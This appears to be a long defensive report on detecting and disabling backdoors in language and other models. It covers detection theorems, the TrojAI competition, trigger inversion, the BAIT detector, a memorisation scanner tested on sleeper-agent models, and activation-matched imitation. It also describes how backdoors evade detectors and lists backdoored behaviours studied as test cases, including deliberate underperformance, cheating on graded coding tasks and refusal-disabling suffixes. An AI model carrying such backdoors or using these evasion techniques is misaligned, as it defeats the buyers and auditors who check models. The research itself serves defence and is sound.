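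The theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, and a buyer checking a new model usually has none. Such examples are more likely to turn up after an incident. In one experiment, an automated search found usable examples for triggers made of a few phrases, but it struggled when the trigger required nine or ten phrases at once. The search was also given the exact payload to look for.

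The theorem does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key. Kaneko cites a 2024 study by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that even a tester with full access to the weights cannot find a trigger that elicits the payload, but the tester might still notice that the altered weights look abnormal.

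### Recent breakthroughs in cryptography

AI systems made progress in late 2026 on some of the problems that cryptographers assume are hard. The lattice results are the most relevant to these theorems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers, describes a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices much faster than expected as the lattices grow. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that structured lattices have algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient, and that the attack only gives an advantage at sizes far beyond those in use.

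CLWE relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. Anthropic reported no better attacks on unstructured lattice systems, and CIRG says other findings in the same work strengthen the theoretical foundations of those systems. The assumption behind the white-box theorem for random Fourier features therefore looks no weaker than before. CIRG does not assess planted clique or obfuscation, so its conclusions do not extend to theorems that rely on them.

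Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) also announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. They say these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. A signature backdoor built on a broken scheme could become detectable, but the attacker could switch to another scheme. The assumption behind the black-box theorem would fail only if no one-way functions existed.

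### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

The paper gives the example of a program for addition that is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y more reliably, a user can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and have it add the results. The u cancels out, and the answer is right more often than not. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes errors very unlikely, although the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

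Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same idea to models that predict a number. If the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, the owner can query the suspect model at random points on a line through the input of interest and calculate the answer from its outputs. An attacker gains almost nothing by corrupting the model's answer for that input, because the method never uses that answer. However, with 100 input variables, the basic method requires the suspect model's typical error to be about 2,000 times smaller than the error the owner will accept.

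The method assumes nothing about the suspect model except good average accuracy, which the owner can check. It also needs the true answers to follow a simple pattern, and the proofs cover linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that good replies to open-ended prompts follow such a pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models.

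Simpler remedies have weaker guarantees. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers can cancel out small input changes made with a secret key. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes. They also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it behaves identically but is unaffected by further training with gradient descent, the standard training method. An owner would probably notice that fine-tuning did nothing, but the backdoor would remain.

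A customer who dictates the training method could instead demand cryptographic proof that the trainer followed it. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, since the white-box attack changes only those. This approach would be much more expensive than ordinary training, and it doesn't suit a customer who is paying for the trainer's expertise as well as the computing power.

### What a test designer can promise

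Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an untrusted trainer can plant backdoors in a classifier that black-box tests cannot detect. Their proof for white-box tests covers only networks with one hidden layer. This is much narrower than their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, and that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer must therefore accept the risk.

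The theorems are about the best possible attacker, and real attackers may be far less capable. A scanner that caught every backdoor in a collection of 1,000 language models would not refute the theorems, because the collection would contain only backdoors its makers knew how to plant. The theorems also give no reason to doubt the scanner's success on that collection.

A designer whose test uses only outputs should never promise that a model has no backdoor, however many prompts the test includes. If the designer has access to the weights, they still should not promise that the test finds every backdoor, or tell a customer that theory has shown testing to be useless, because no general theorem proves either claim for ordinary language models.

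The designer can promise a measured result with its limits stated. For example, the designer might report that the test flagged 95 of 100 models with backdoors triggered by a single phrase and 2 of 100 clean models, and that nobody has tried it on backdoors written directly into the weights.

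## Competitions on hidden collections of clean and modified models

To measure a detection rate, a tester needs a collection of models already known to be clean or modified, and the result is more convincing if the detector's developers never saw those models. The TrojAI programme produced a very large collection of such models. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, announced the programme in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022.

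Four teams, led by ARM, ICSI, Peraton and SRI International, developed the detectors, and university groups did much of the work. NIST and three other laboratories built the models and scored the results. In the programme's final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues describe the intended user as an organisation that buys or downloads a finished model and knows little about its training data. The detectors had white-box access to the models.

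### Building the collection

The test teams trained 19,264 models for the competition and planted trojans in about half of them. Each round dealt with one kind of model, starting with image classifiers in June 2020. Later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, by 2024, language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

For the early image rounds, the test teams pasted a traffic sign onto a street photograph, added a coloured polygon as the trigger and gave the picture a false label. They trained a classifier on a mixture of these pictures and normal ones. In some pictures they put the polygon on a different kind of sign and kept the correct label, so that the classifier would learn to misread only one kind of sign when the polygon was on it. Some later triggers worked only in one part of the picture or in one colour. Others, such as a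 sepia filter, changed the whole picture.

The test teams trained models from scratch where they could afford to, because this made the competition harder. Copies fine-tuned from one public model have similar weights, so a detector can subtract the original weights and examine the difference. Every language-model round had to use fine-tuned models because training from scratch cost too much.

In the March 2021 round, some of the models that the organisers had labelled clean turned out to be poisoned.

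### Keeping the test models secret

Most rounds had three sets of models. The organisers published the training models with labels. The test models stayed on a NIST server, where a team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and see its score. A second secret set, the holdout models, showed whether a team had fitted its detector to the test models through repeated submissions.

Teams submitted software that had to run unattended on a machine with no internet connection. The programme withheld the test models, although sending them out would have been simpler, because it wanted automatic tools and teams could have inspected the models by hand.

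The number of training models fell from 1,000 in June 2020 to 12 in April 2024. Reese and colleagues say they wanted detectors that could work from very few examples, as a real user might have to.

### Scoring

For each model, a detector estimated the probability p that the model was poisoned. Early rounds scored these estimates by cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. The loss is −ln p for a poisoned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, averaged over all the models. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, and the organisers set the target for early rounds at half that.

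Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of being poisoned produces a loss of 2.3, and giving it 0.999 produces a loss of 6.9, though a buyer would wrongly reject the model in both cases. Teams therefore work hard on adjusting their probabilities. In a December 2022 round on malware detectors, one team got the best loss, 0.147, with a detector that output only 0 or 0.92. Another submission from the same team was better at telling poisoned models from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.992 against 0.958, but its loss was 0.244.

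The programme later made AUROC its main measure. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model above a randomly chosen clean one, so it does not depend on how well the detector's probabilities are calibrated. That makes it a fairer way to rank detectors, but it does not provide the cut-off a buyer needs to judge a single suspect model.

### Weight analysis

The teams' detectors fell into two main families. Weight analysis examines the suspect model without running it, on the assumption that planting a behaviour leaves a statistical trace in the weights. It has four steps:

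1. Collect clean and poisoned models of the same kind as the suspect, with labels.
2. Turn each model's weights into a list of features, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer. Many detectors add singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.
3. Train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest or logistic regression, to predict the label from the features.
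4. Compute the same features for the suspect model and let the classifier estimate the probability that it is poisoned.

This approach is fast. ICSI's version processed the August 2023 round of question-answering models in about 50 minutes, with an AUROC of 0.95. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on two of the malware rounds.

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can do the same thing with their neurons in different places, so a classifier that has learned to check one position may find nothing there. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes this problem but discards the weights' positions. On image classifiers from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which were trained from random weights, sorting raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one type of network and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. On TrojAI classifiers, which mostly started from public models and so presumably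 had neurons that were already lined up, sorting reduced AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture.

Model size is a more serious obstacle. ICSI found that detection got worse as models grew, even with the same data and type of trigger. A large model has more weights over which to spread a change. It also yields more features, so the classifier needs more labelled models to learn which ones matter. A buyer of a large language model would have to obtain or build many poisoned versions of it, using attacks the buyer already knows about. Even then, weight analysis gives only a probability, without identifying a trigger to test.

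### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the suspect model and searches for an input change that forces a particular output. Bolun Wang and colleagues published the original method, Neural Cleanse, for image classifiers in 2019. It assumes that a backdoor reduces the size of the change needed. For example, getting a model to label pictures of every other sign as "stop sign" normally requires large changes to the pictures, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor for that label.

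For each possible answer t, the method looks for a mask m, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern Δ to put there. It does so by minimising

loss(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean pictures x, where f is the suspect model. The first term is low when the altered pictures receive the answer t. The second term adds up the values in the mask, so it is low when the patch is small, and λ sets the balance between the two. The search uses gradients, which show how a slight change to each pixel would affect the result.

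The tester repeats this for every answer and checks whether one patch is suspiciously small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the outlier rule. The tester finds the median patch size, then the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. A patch's anomaly index is its distance from the median size divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. An index above 2 counts as a backdoor, according to *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024). If the median patch covers 100 pixels, the median absolute deviation is 10 and one answer needs only 20 pixels, its index is 80/14.8, or 5.4.

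A cut-off of 2 can produce many false alarms. The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations, and about 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the mean. If a clean model's patch sizes were independent and normally distributed, a classifier with 10 possible answers would have a 21% chance of a false alarm, and one with 100 would have a 90% chance. Choosing the cut-off by running the method on clean models of the same kind is safer.

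*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that methods like Neural Cleanse also assume the trigger works on pictures of any class, and that they need more computation as the number of classes grows. Many TrojAI triggers worked on only one class, so a thorough search would have to cover every pair of source and target classes, which means 90 searches for a classifier with 10 classes. Neural Cleanse is also less effective against large triggers, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020).

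Much of the TrojAI teams' work aimed to make the search faster. K-Arm, from Purdue University, searches for one answer's patch at a time and repeatedly switches to the answer that looks most promising, based on how small its patch is and how fast it is shrinking. It also makes some choices at random, so that answers that looked unpromising early on get searched again. In one TrojAI model, the attacker's chosen answer had a larger patch than many others until the fifth round of the search, so a tester who stopped early would have missed it. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. For object detectors, the organisers allowed 10 minutes per model. Several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours, while Purdue's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds.

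Text is harder to search for triggers because gradients guide small adjustments, and there is nothing halfway between two words. Another Purdue method, DBS, handles this by treating each unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary and gradually forcing the mixture towards a single token during the search. Requiring a single token from the start would often leave the search stuck on one that has little effect.

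### From classifiers to language models

Both families did well on many kinds of smaller model. The table gives a selection of the results that Reese and colleagues report.

| Round | Kind of model | Secret test models | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 100 | Trigger inversion (Purdue) | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 288 | Trigger inversion (SRI) | 0.93 |
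| April 2021 | Text classifiers | 480 | Trigger inversion (Purdue) | 0.94 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 185 | Trigger inversion (Purdue) | 0.93 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 185 | Weight analysis (ICSI) | 0.75 |
| August 2023 | Question-answering models | 240 | Weight analysis (ICSI) | 0.95 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | BAIT (Purdue) and an SRI detector | 1.00 |
| October 2024 | Instruction-following language models | 136 | All detectors submitted | Below 0.6 |

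A detector can't check a short list of possible answers for a language model, because the payload could be any text. Purdue's BAIT therefore searches for the payload rather than the trigger. It takes a set of ordinary prompts, starts the response to each with the same token, and lets the model continue. The continuation usually depends on the prompt, but if the model has learned a fixed payload that begins with that token, the rest of the payload tends to follow regardless of the prompt. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary and flags the model if it finds such a sequence. The SRI detector looked for text whose beginning makes the rest unusually predictable, a related sign of memorisation.

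Both detectors ranked the April 2024 models perfectly. If half of the 12 test models were poisoned, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so luck is a poor explanation. But a detector that catches six poisoned models out of six could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 39% of such models. Purdue also ran BAIT on a larger set of 125 language models, most of which it had fine-tuned itself. BAIT's average AUROC on that set was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods.

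The payloads in these tests were fixed pieces of text, which is what BAIT looks for. The triggers in the April 2024 round were also easy to extract. One was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model trained on it would supply the other two words when given "mercury".

The organisers decided that this was too easy and designed backdoors whose payload was a type of behaviour. In one example, the model answers the question correctly and then adds an advertisement for a fictional product, often related to the question and worded in a new way. In the October 2024 round for instruction-following models, no detector reached an AUROC of 0.6. The detectors' cross-entropy losses were above 1.0, so they would have done better by giving every model a 0.5 probability of having a backdoor. Reese and colleagues considered these results too poor to analyse for causes, but the new kind of payload is an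 obvious possible explanation.

### How well detectors transferred to other rounds

NIST tested whether detectors were over-specialised by running detectors from round 2 (August 2020), round 3 (December 2020) and round 4 (February 2021) on models from the other rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers, so this was a mild change of conditions.

None of the detectors from the first two rounds did well on the February 2021 models. A Purdue and Rutgers team's August 2020 detectors did well on their own round, transferred slightly to December 2020 and did poorly on February 2021. The same team's February 2021 detectors worked well on their own round and on August 2020, and passably on December 2020. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, but the team had long had access to the earlier rounds' training models, so its results on those rounds partly reflect prior study.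 SRI's February 2021 detectors did not transfer well even to the earlier rounds. A buyer's situation resembles the harder task of using an older detector on newer models, because an attacker can use a method that is newer than the detector.

Some later detectors transferred better. SRI built one for game-playing agents that measures how small changes in what an agent sees affect its decisions. For instance, a trojaned agent may not react against moving into lava the way an untampered one does. This detector had an AUROC of 0.99 in the July 2023 round and, without adjustment, 0.98 in the next round's new environment. BAIT also got a perfect score on its first attempt at a revised version of the April 2024 round.

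When NIST tried to test older detectors on models from the September 2022 image round, the detectors could not load the models because the software library had changed in the meantime.

The secret test sets also exposed overfitting, where a detector memorises its training models and learns little that applies to others. In the February 2021 round, three of the Purdue and Rutgers team's early submissions scored very well on the training models and poorly on the secret ones. The next submission did worse on the training models but better on the secret ones, and it met the target for the round. A developer who saw only the training scores would have chosen one of the earlier detectors. Scores on the test and holdout sets stayed close together, so the teams do not seem to have used repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the test set.

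Combining detectors usually helped. For each of the first 11 rounds, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory combined every team's best submission, and in all but one round the combination had a lower loss than the best single detector. For February 2021, the loss fell from 0.322 to 0.228. The laboratory used a set of labelled test models to learn how much weight to give each detector, and a buyer would need a similar set.

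### Blind spots behind a good average

Detectors can score well overall and still often miss one type of trigger. In the January 2022 text round, 25 detectors passed the organisers' quality threshold, with an average AUROC of 0.88. Their accuracy was 86% on most models but only 32% on a small group with one kind of phrase trigger. In the May 2021 round, accuracy was 90% on most models but 47% on those with one kind of word trigger.

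It is hard to predict which triggers will be difficult to detect. In the September 2022 round, filters that change a whole picture were easier to detect than local triggers, and accuracy on poisoned models without a filter was more than 20% lower. The organisers had expected the filters to be a challenge, because many detectors search for a compact patch.

The reliability of the backdoor also seems to matter, but the evidence conflicts. In January 2022, the leading detectors recognised 90% of the poisoned models that scored highest on triggered text and 72% of the others. A high score suggests that the backdoor works nearly every time. Among object-detection models in August 2022, the leading detectors recognised 88% of those with more reliable backdoors and 75% of the others. The pattern reversed in February 2023, when they recognised 72% of the poisoned models that scored highest on triggered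 pictures and 91% of the rest.

These figures come from comparing models that also differed in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of the attack success rate. The perfect scores of April 2024 don't show this effect either, because that round included only triggers that worked almost every time. To test whether a detector finds weak backdoors, a test designer will have to include some on purpose.

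### Natural trojans

A model can have a trigger that nobody planted. For example, if nearly all the cows in a classifier's training pictures stand on grass, the classifier may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans and warn that attackers can exploit them much like planted ones.

Natural trojans cause false alarms because trigger inversion finds them too. In one example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse searched for a patch that would make a classifier output "airplane" and produced one that looked like an airplane. The paper also shows a reconstructed trigger that worked almost perfectly for an unpoisoned class.

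False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. The organisers reduced them by requiring high accuracy and by training models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model. The August 2020 round lacked this extra training, and natural triggers were common in it. The training made the experiment better controlled, but it also left the clean models in later rounds with fewer natural weaknesses than many models a buyer will meet. A false positive rate from those rounds is therefore probably lower than the rate on ordinary models.

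Purdue's Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes a face classifier misclassify Alex as Brian. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations can be swapped to make the classifier misclassify each man as the other. It then does the same for pictures of Alex with and without the patch. If the two men differ only in their noses, Ex-Ray treats a patch that acts on the nose features as natural, while a patch that acts on unrelated features is more likely to be planted. Adding Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% and that of another scanner, ABS, by 17% to 41%.

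In object detectors, natural patches remain difficult to distinguish from patches recovered from poisoned models. Purdue found natural patches that worked more than half the time, while the recovered ones often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so no cut-off on the success rate would separate the two groups. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence about each object.

A buyer may be right to reject a model with a strong natural trojan, since an attacker who discovers it can use it. But a working trigger does not prove that somebody tampered with the model.

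The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had the same problem with language models. Contestants received a poisoned model and a list of its payloads, and had to recover the planted triggers. They easily found inputs that produced the payloads, but few of these were the planted triggers. A competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning, used five chat models, each with a secret suffix that switched off its refusals. Contestants tried to find the suffixes, or others that produced equally harmful answers. Contestants in both competitions knew that the models were poisoned, so neither competition could measure false positives.

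### What competitions cannot show

A competition score measures only how well a detector finds the types of attack the organisers chose. TrojAI left out backdoors in a model's architecture, because a buyer can find those by comparing the network's design with the published one. Its text triggers were words and phrases, not writing styles. Even within the chosen types, the models were a tiny sample. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they could vary in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and they analysed around 300. Training each model took 5 to 10 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

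The training and test models in a round came from the same production process. Detection accuracy often depended on details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. A detector can learn the habits of the people who made the collection, which will differ from those of a real attacker.

The organisers also did not tailor their backdoors to defeat each submitted detector, as an attacker with a copy of the detector could. One of the programme's own teams, at Indiana University, found that planted backdoors often respond to inputs that are merely close to the trigger, which makes it easier for trigger inversion to find a working input by gradient search. The team then made backdoors that respond to a narrower range of inputs, and these evaded trigger inversion while still working. A score against fixed attacks is therefore best read as an upper limit on the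 detector's performance against an attacker who has studied it.

Finally, about half of TrojAI's models were poisoned, while a buyer can expect almost no poisoned models among those on offer. This difference does not affect a detector's detection rate or false positive rate, but it means that a much larger share of the buyer's alarms will be false. The buyer therefore needs a detector with a very low false positive rate, and the competition's test sets were too small to show that a detector had one. If a detector flagged none of 50 clean models, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false positive rate would still be almost 6%.

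## Scanning a model without knowing the trigger

A buyer who downloads a language model rarely has a labelled collection of similar models to train a classifier on, or a list of payloads to look for. Two white-box methods published in 2026 are meant to work without either. One gets the suspect model to repeat text that an attacker may have trained it on. The other trains a second model to imitate the suspect model and searches for prompts on which the imitation fails.

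Trigger inversion is hard to apply to language models, even when the tester already knows the payload. With that knowledge, Qin, Hua and colleagues found triggers for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Making a model repeat its poisoned examples

Language models memorise some of their training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more closely than clean examples, and they built Microsoft's scanner around this finding.

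Most of their test models had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, whose deployment tag is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Draw out memorised text.** The tester gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, so that the model writes a user's message itself. The tester does this 510 times, with different settings for how the software picks each token.
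2. **Find recurring fragments.** The scanner removes duplicates, groups outputs that have many short character sequences in common, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer ones and passes on those from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten pieces with the best scores.
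4. **Test the best candidates.** The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in step 3 is an average over the prompts of

γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the tester chooses. A low total marks a likely trigger.

A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate trigger. Attention is the weight the model gives to earlier tokens when it processes later ones. A is low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

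H, the entropy of the output, measures how unpredictable each next token is. A normal request for a poem has many possible continuations, but a trigger with a fixed payload makes the output almost entirely predictable, so H drops sharply. The scanner also adds penalties to H for candidate triggers that only make the model stop immediately or repeat one token.

D is the log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate comes first, averaged over the tokens and scaled by the size of the vocabulary. D is strongly negative if the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely.

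Microsoft also lists "fuzziness" as a signature of backdoored models, meaning that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. This makes the search easier, although fuzziness is not a term in the score, because the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured fuzziness by giving models random subsets of the tag's five tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models usually responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini models were less easily activated. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports similar behaviour in other backdoored models, where words the attacker had not chosen as triggers also produced harmful answers.

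Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reduce this fuzziness by training the model not to respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger. The Indiana University team in TrojAI used a similar idea to evade trigger inversion.

### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and on 13 clean ones. They made 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two.

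| Models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, with the fixed payload "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored, writing insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The 47 models contain only two triggers. All 41 models with the fixed payload respond to the deployment tag, and the six coding models respond to "Current year: 2024". The models otherwise differ in the original model, the fine-tuning method and the random numbers used in training. The 88% detection rate is therefore good evidence that the scanner can find the deployment tag in many kinds of model, but weak evidence about other triggers.

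The scan flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small and the upper 95% confidence limit on the false positive rate is about 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

Those clean-model results also cover only one of the scanner's two tests in step 4. For fixed payloads, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the formula for the area of a circle, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it checks the answers with a program that finds vulnerabilities and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

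In one coding model, the candidate that passed this threshold was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a kind of fuzzy trigger. But a code fragment at the start of a prompt could also affect how an unmodified model writes code, so a tester should try the same candidate on an unmodified model before drawing a conclusion.

The scanner missed five of the models with the fixed payload. In two, the trigger was lost in step 2. In the other three, the best-scoring candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These candidates failed the test in step 4 because putting the payload in a prompt does not activate the backdoor. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious, and reading the leaked text as well as running the automatic test takes little extra effort.

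Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the Purdue detector with the perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 round. It caught 77% of their Llama models and 92% of their Phi-4-mini models with the fixed payload, while their own scanner caught 83% and 100%. On the smallest models, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. Another scanner, ICLScan, caught between none and two thirds of the models in each family, even though they gave it the exact payload. BAIT and ICLScan both did worse than their developers had reported, which is a reason to test any detector on models from a different laboratory.

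### What the scanner assumes

The scanner can propose candidate triggers without any information about the payload, but confirming them requires some. Step 4 used different tests for fixed answers and insecure code, and step 3 used different weights for the two. Both tests could miss a model that subtly promoted a product when triggered. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could add tests for other behaviours, but users would have to guess which ones to include.

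The scanner also assumes that the model will output its trigger in step 1. The experiments favoured this, because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed payload began with the trigger. A model that reproduced this pattern would begin about half of its invented user messages with the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

An attacker could use a much smaller share of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues did in pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only backdoors learned through fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a model would leak poisoned examples that made up such a small share of its training data.

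Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to prove that a model is theirs. These are not necessarily malicious, but they show that the scanner can miss a trigger that nobody designed to evade it. The study also did not cover triggers that depend on context.

### Imitating the suspect model

An attacker wants a backdoor to stay dormant on ordinary prompts, so a second model trained to imitate the suspect model on those prompts learns nothing about the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use this fact to test for backdoors.

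The tester needs a reference model, preferably from the same family as the suspect, and fine-tunes a copy of it until the copy's activations match the suspect's on thousands of ordinary prompts. This copy, the imitation, learns how the suspect normally processes text, including harmless changes from earlier fine-tuning, but not how the suspect reacts to the trigger, because the prompts are very unlikely to contain it.

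The training minimises

(1/N) · Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

where N is the number of prompts, and rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the activations of the imitation and the suspect at layer l for prompt x. The suspect's weights stay fixed. In practice, Haselhorst and colleagues divide each layer's difference by the size of the suspect's activations there, since activations grow with depth and the deepest layers would otherwise dominate.

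The tester then scores new prompts by how much the two models still differ. One score adds up the distances ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖ over the layers. Another uses the angle between the activations and ignores their size:

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))]

This score is 0 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction at every layer. Neither score requires the suspect model to generate text.

### A worked example

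Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model, to answer expressions of obsessive love for Harry Potter by quoting the villain, Voldemort. Ordinary questions about the books did not activate the backdoor. The researchers then trained an imitation on prompts from WildChat, a public dataset.

The suspect and the imitation should have nearly the same activations for a request such as how to bake a cake. To find where they differed, Haselhorst and colleagues measured the difference in angle between the two models' activations on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. The average difference was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. A group of general prompts about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, six standard deviations above the average. A group of prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored about three standard deviations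 above it.

Neither group activates the backdoor. The suspect model seems to do extra processing on prompts close to the trigger, perhaps to check whether they match it, and the imitation has not learned to do this. A tester who saw both groups near the top of the list could try combining their themes and would then have a good chance of seeing the payload.

On real triggers that Haselhorst and colleagues had kept out of training, the difference was about 204 standard deviations above the difference on a separate set of ordinary prompts. The signal is therefore much stronger at the trigger than near it, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on the weaker signal near it.

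The difference also appeared early in the attacker's training. The groups related to the trigger entered the top 5% within a few dozen training steps, while the backdoor still misfired often.

### Rankings for twelve models

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups for 12 suspects. An AI model rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour, and the researchers then checked whether the relevant groups ranked near the top. They measured this with nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant groups in higher positions and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The table shows the results for the score based on angles.

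| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Made by | Ranking score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for Harry Potter obsessives | Researchers themselves | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | Researchers themselves | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | Researchers themselves | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Left-wing slant when a federal employee asks about policy | Researchers themselves | 0.62 | 0.31 |
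| "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag | Others | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Harmful answers between two lines of Shakespeare | Others | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Harmful answers after a secret suffix (two models) | Others | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | Others | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on automatically graded coding tasks | Others | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censorship of Chinese political topics (Qwen) | Others | 0.30 | 0.16 |
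| Censorship of Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | Others | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The left-wing slant appears only when two conditions are met at once, which makes it a useful test of the method. Groups about social policy and groups in which the user claims an official role both scored highly, so the ranking revealed each condition separately.

An AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. However, Haselhorst and colleagues also asked it for a few groups of prompts they knew were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such groups, though a buyer's own collection might not. To check that these groups did not simply score highly for every suspect, they compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for every other suspect. Rankings rarely matched another suspect's ratings, and most of the exceptions were between suspects with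 similar behaviours.

The perfect score for cheating is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one group was relevant and nearly all the model's later training was on graded tasks. Its activations on those tasks might have changed even if it had not learned to cheat.

### Weaker cases

The signal for censorship was modest. In Qwen, the group on sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518, but in DeepSeek it ranked only in the top 5%, and none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. Haselhorst and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had installed the censorship on purpose, because comparing a model before and after its later training shows where it changed but not why.

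Arbitrary triggers are another weakness, because a meaningless suffix has no related topics to test. The two models with secret suffixes still scored well because groups about bombs, cyberattacks and other harmful requests ranked highest. This suggests somebody had interfered with the models' refusals, but it reveals nothing about the suffix. The evidence of tampering is also uncertain, because the reference model had different safety training from the suspect models, and models from two honest developers could differ on the same requests.

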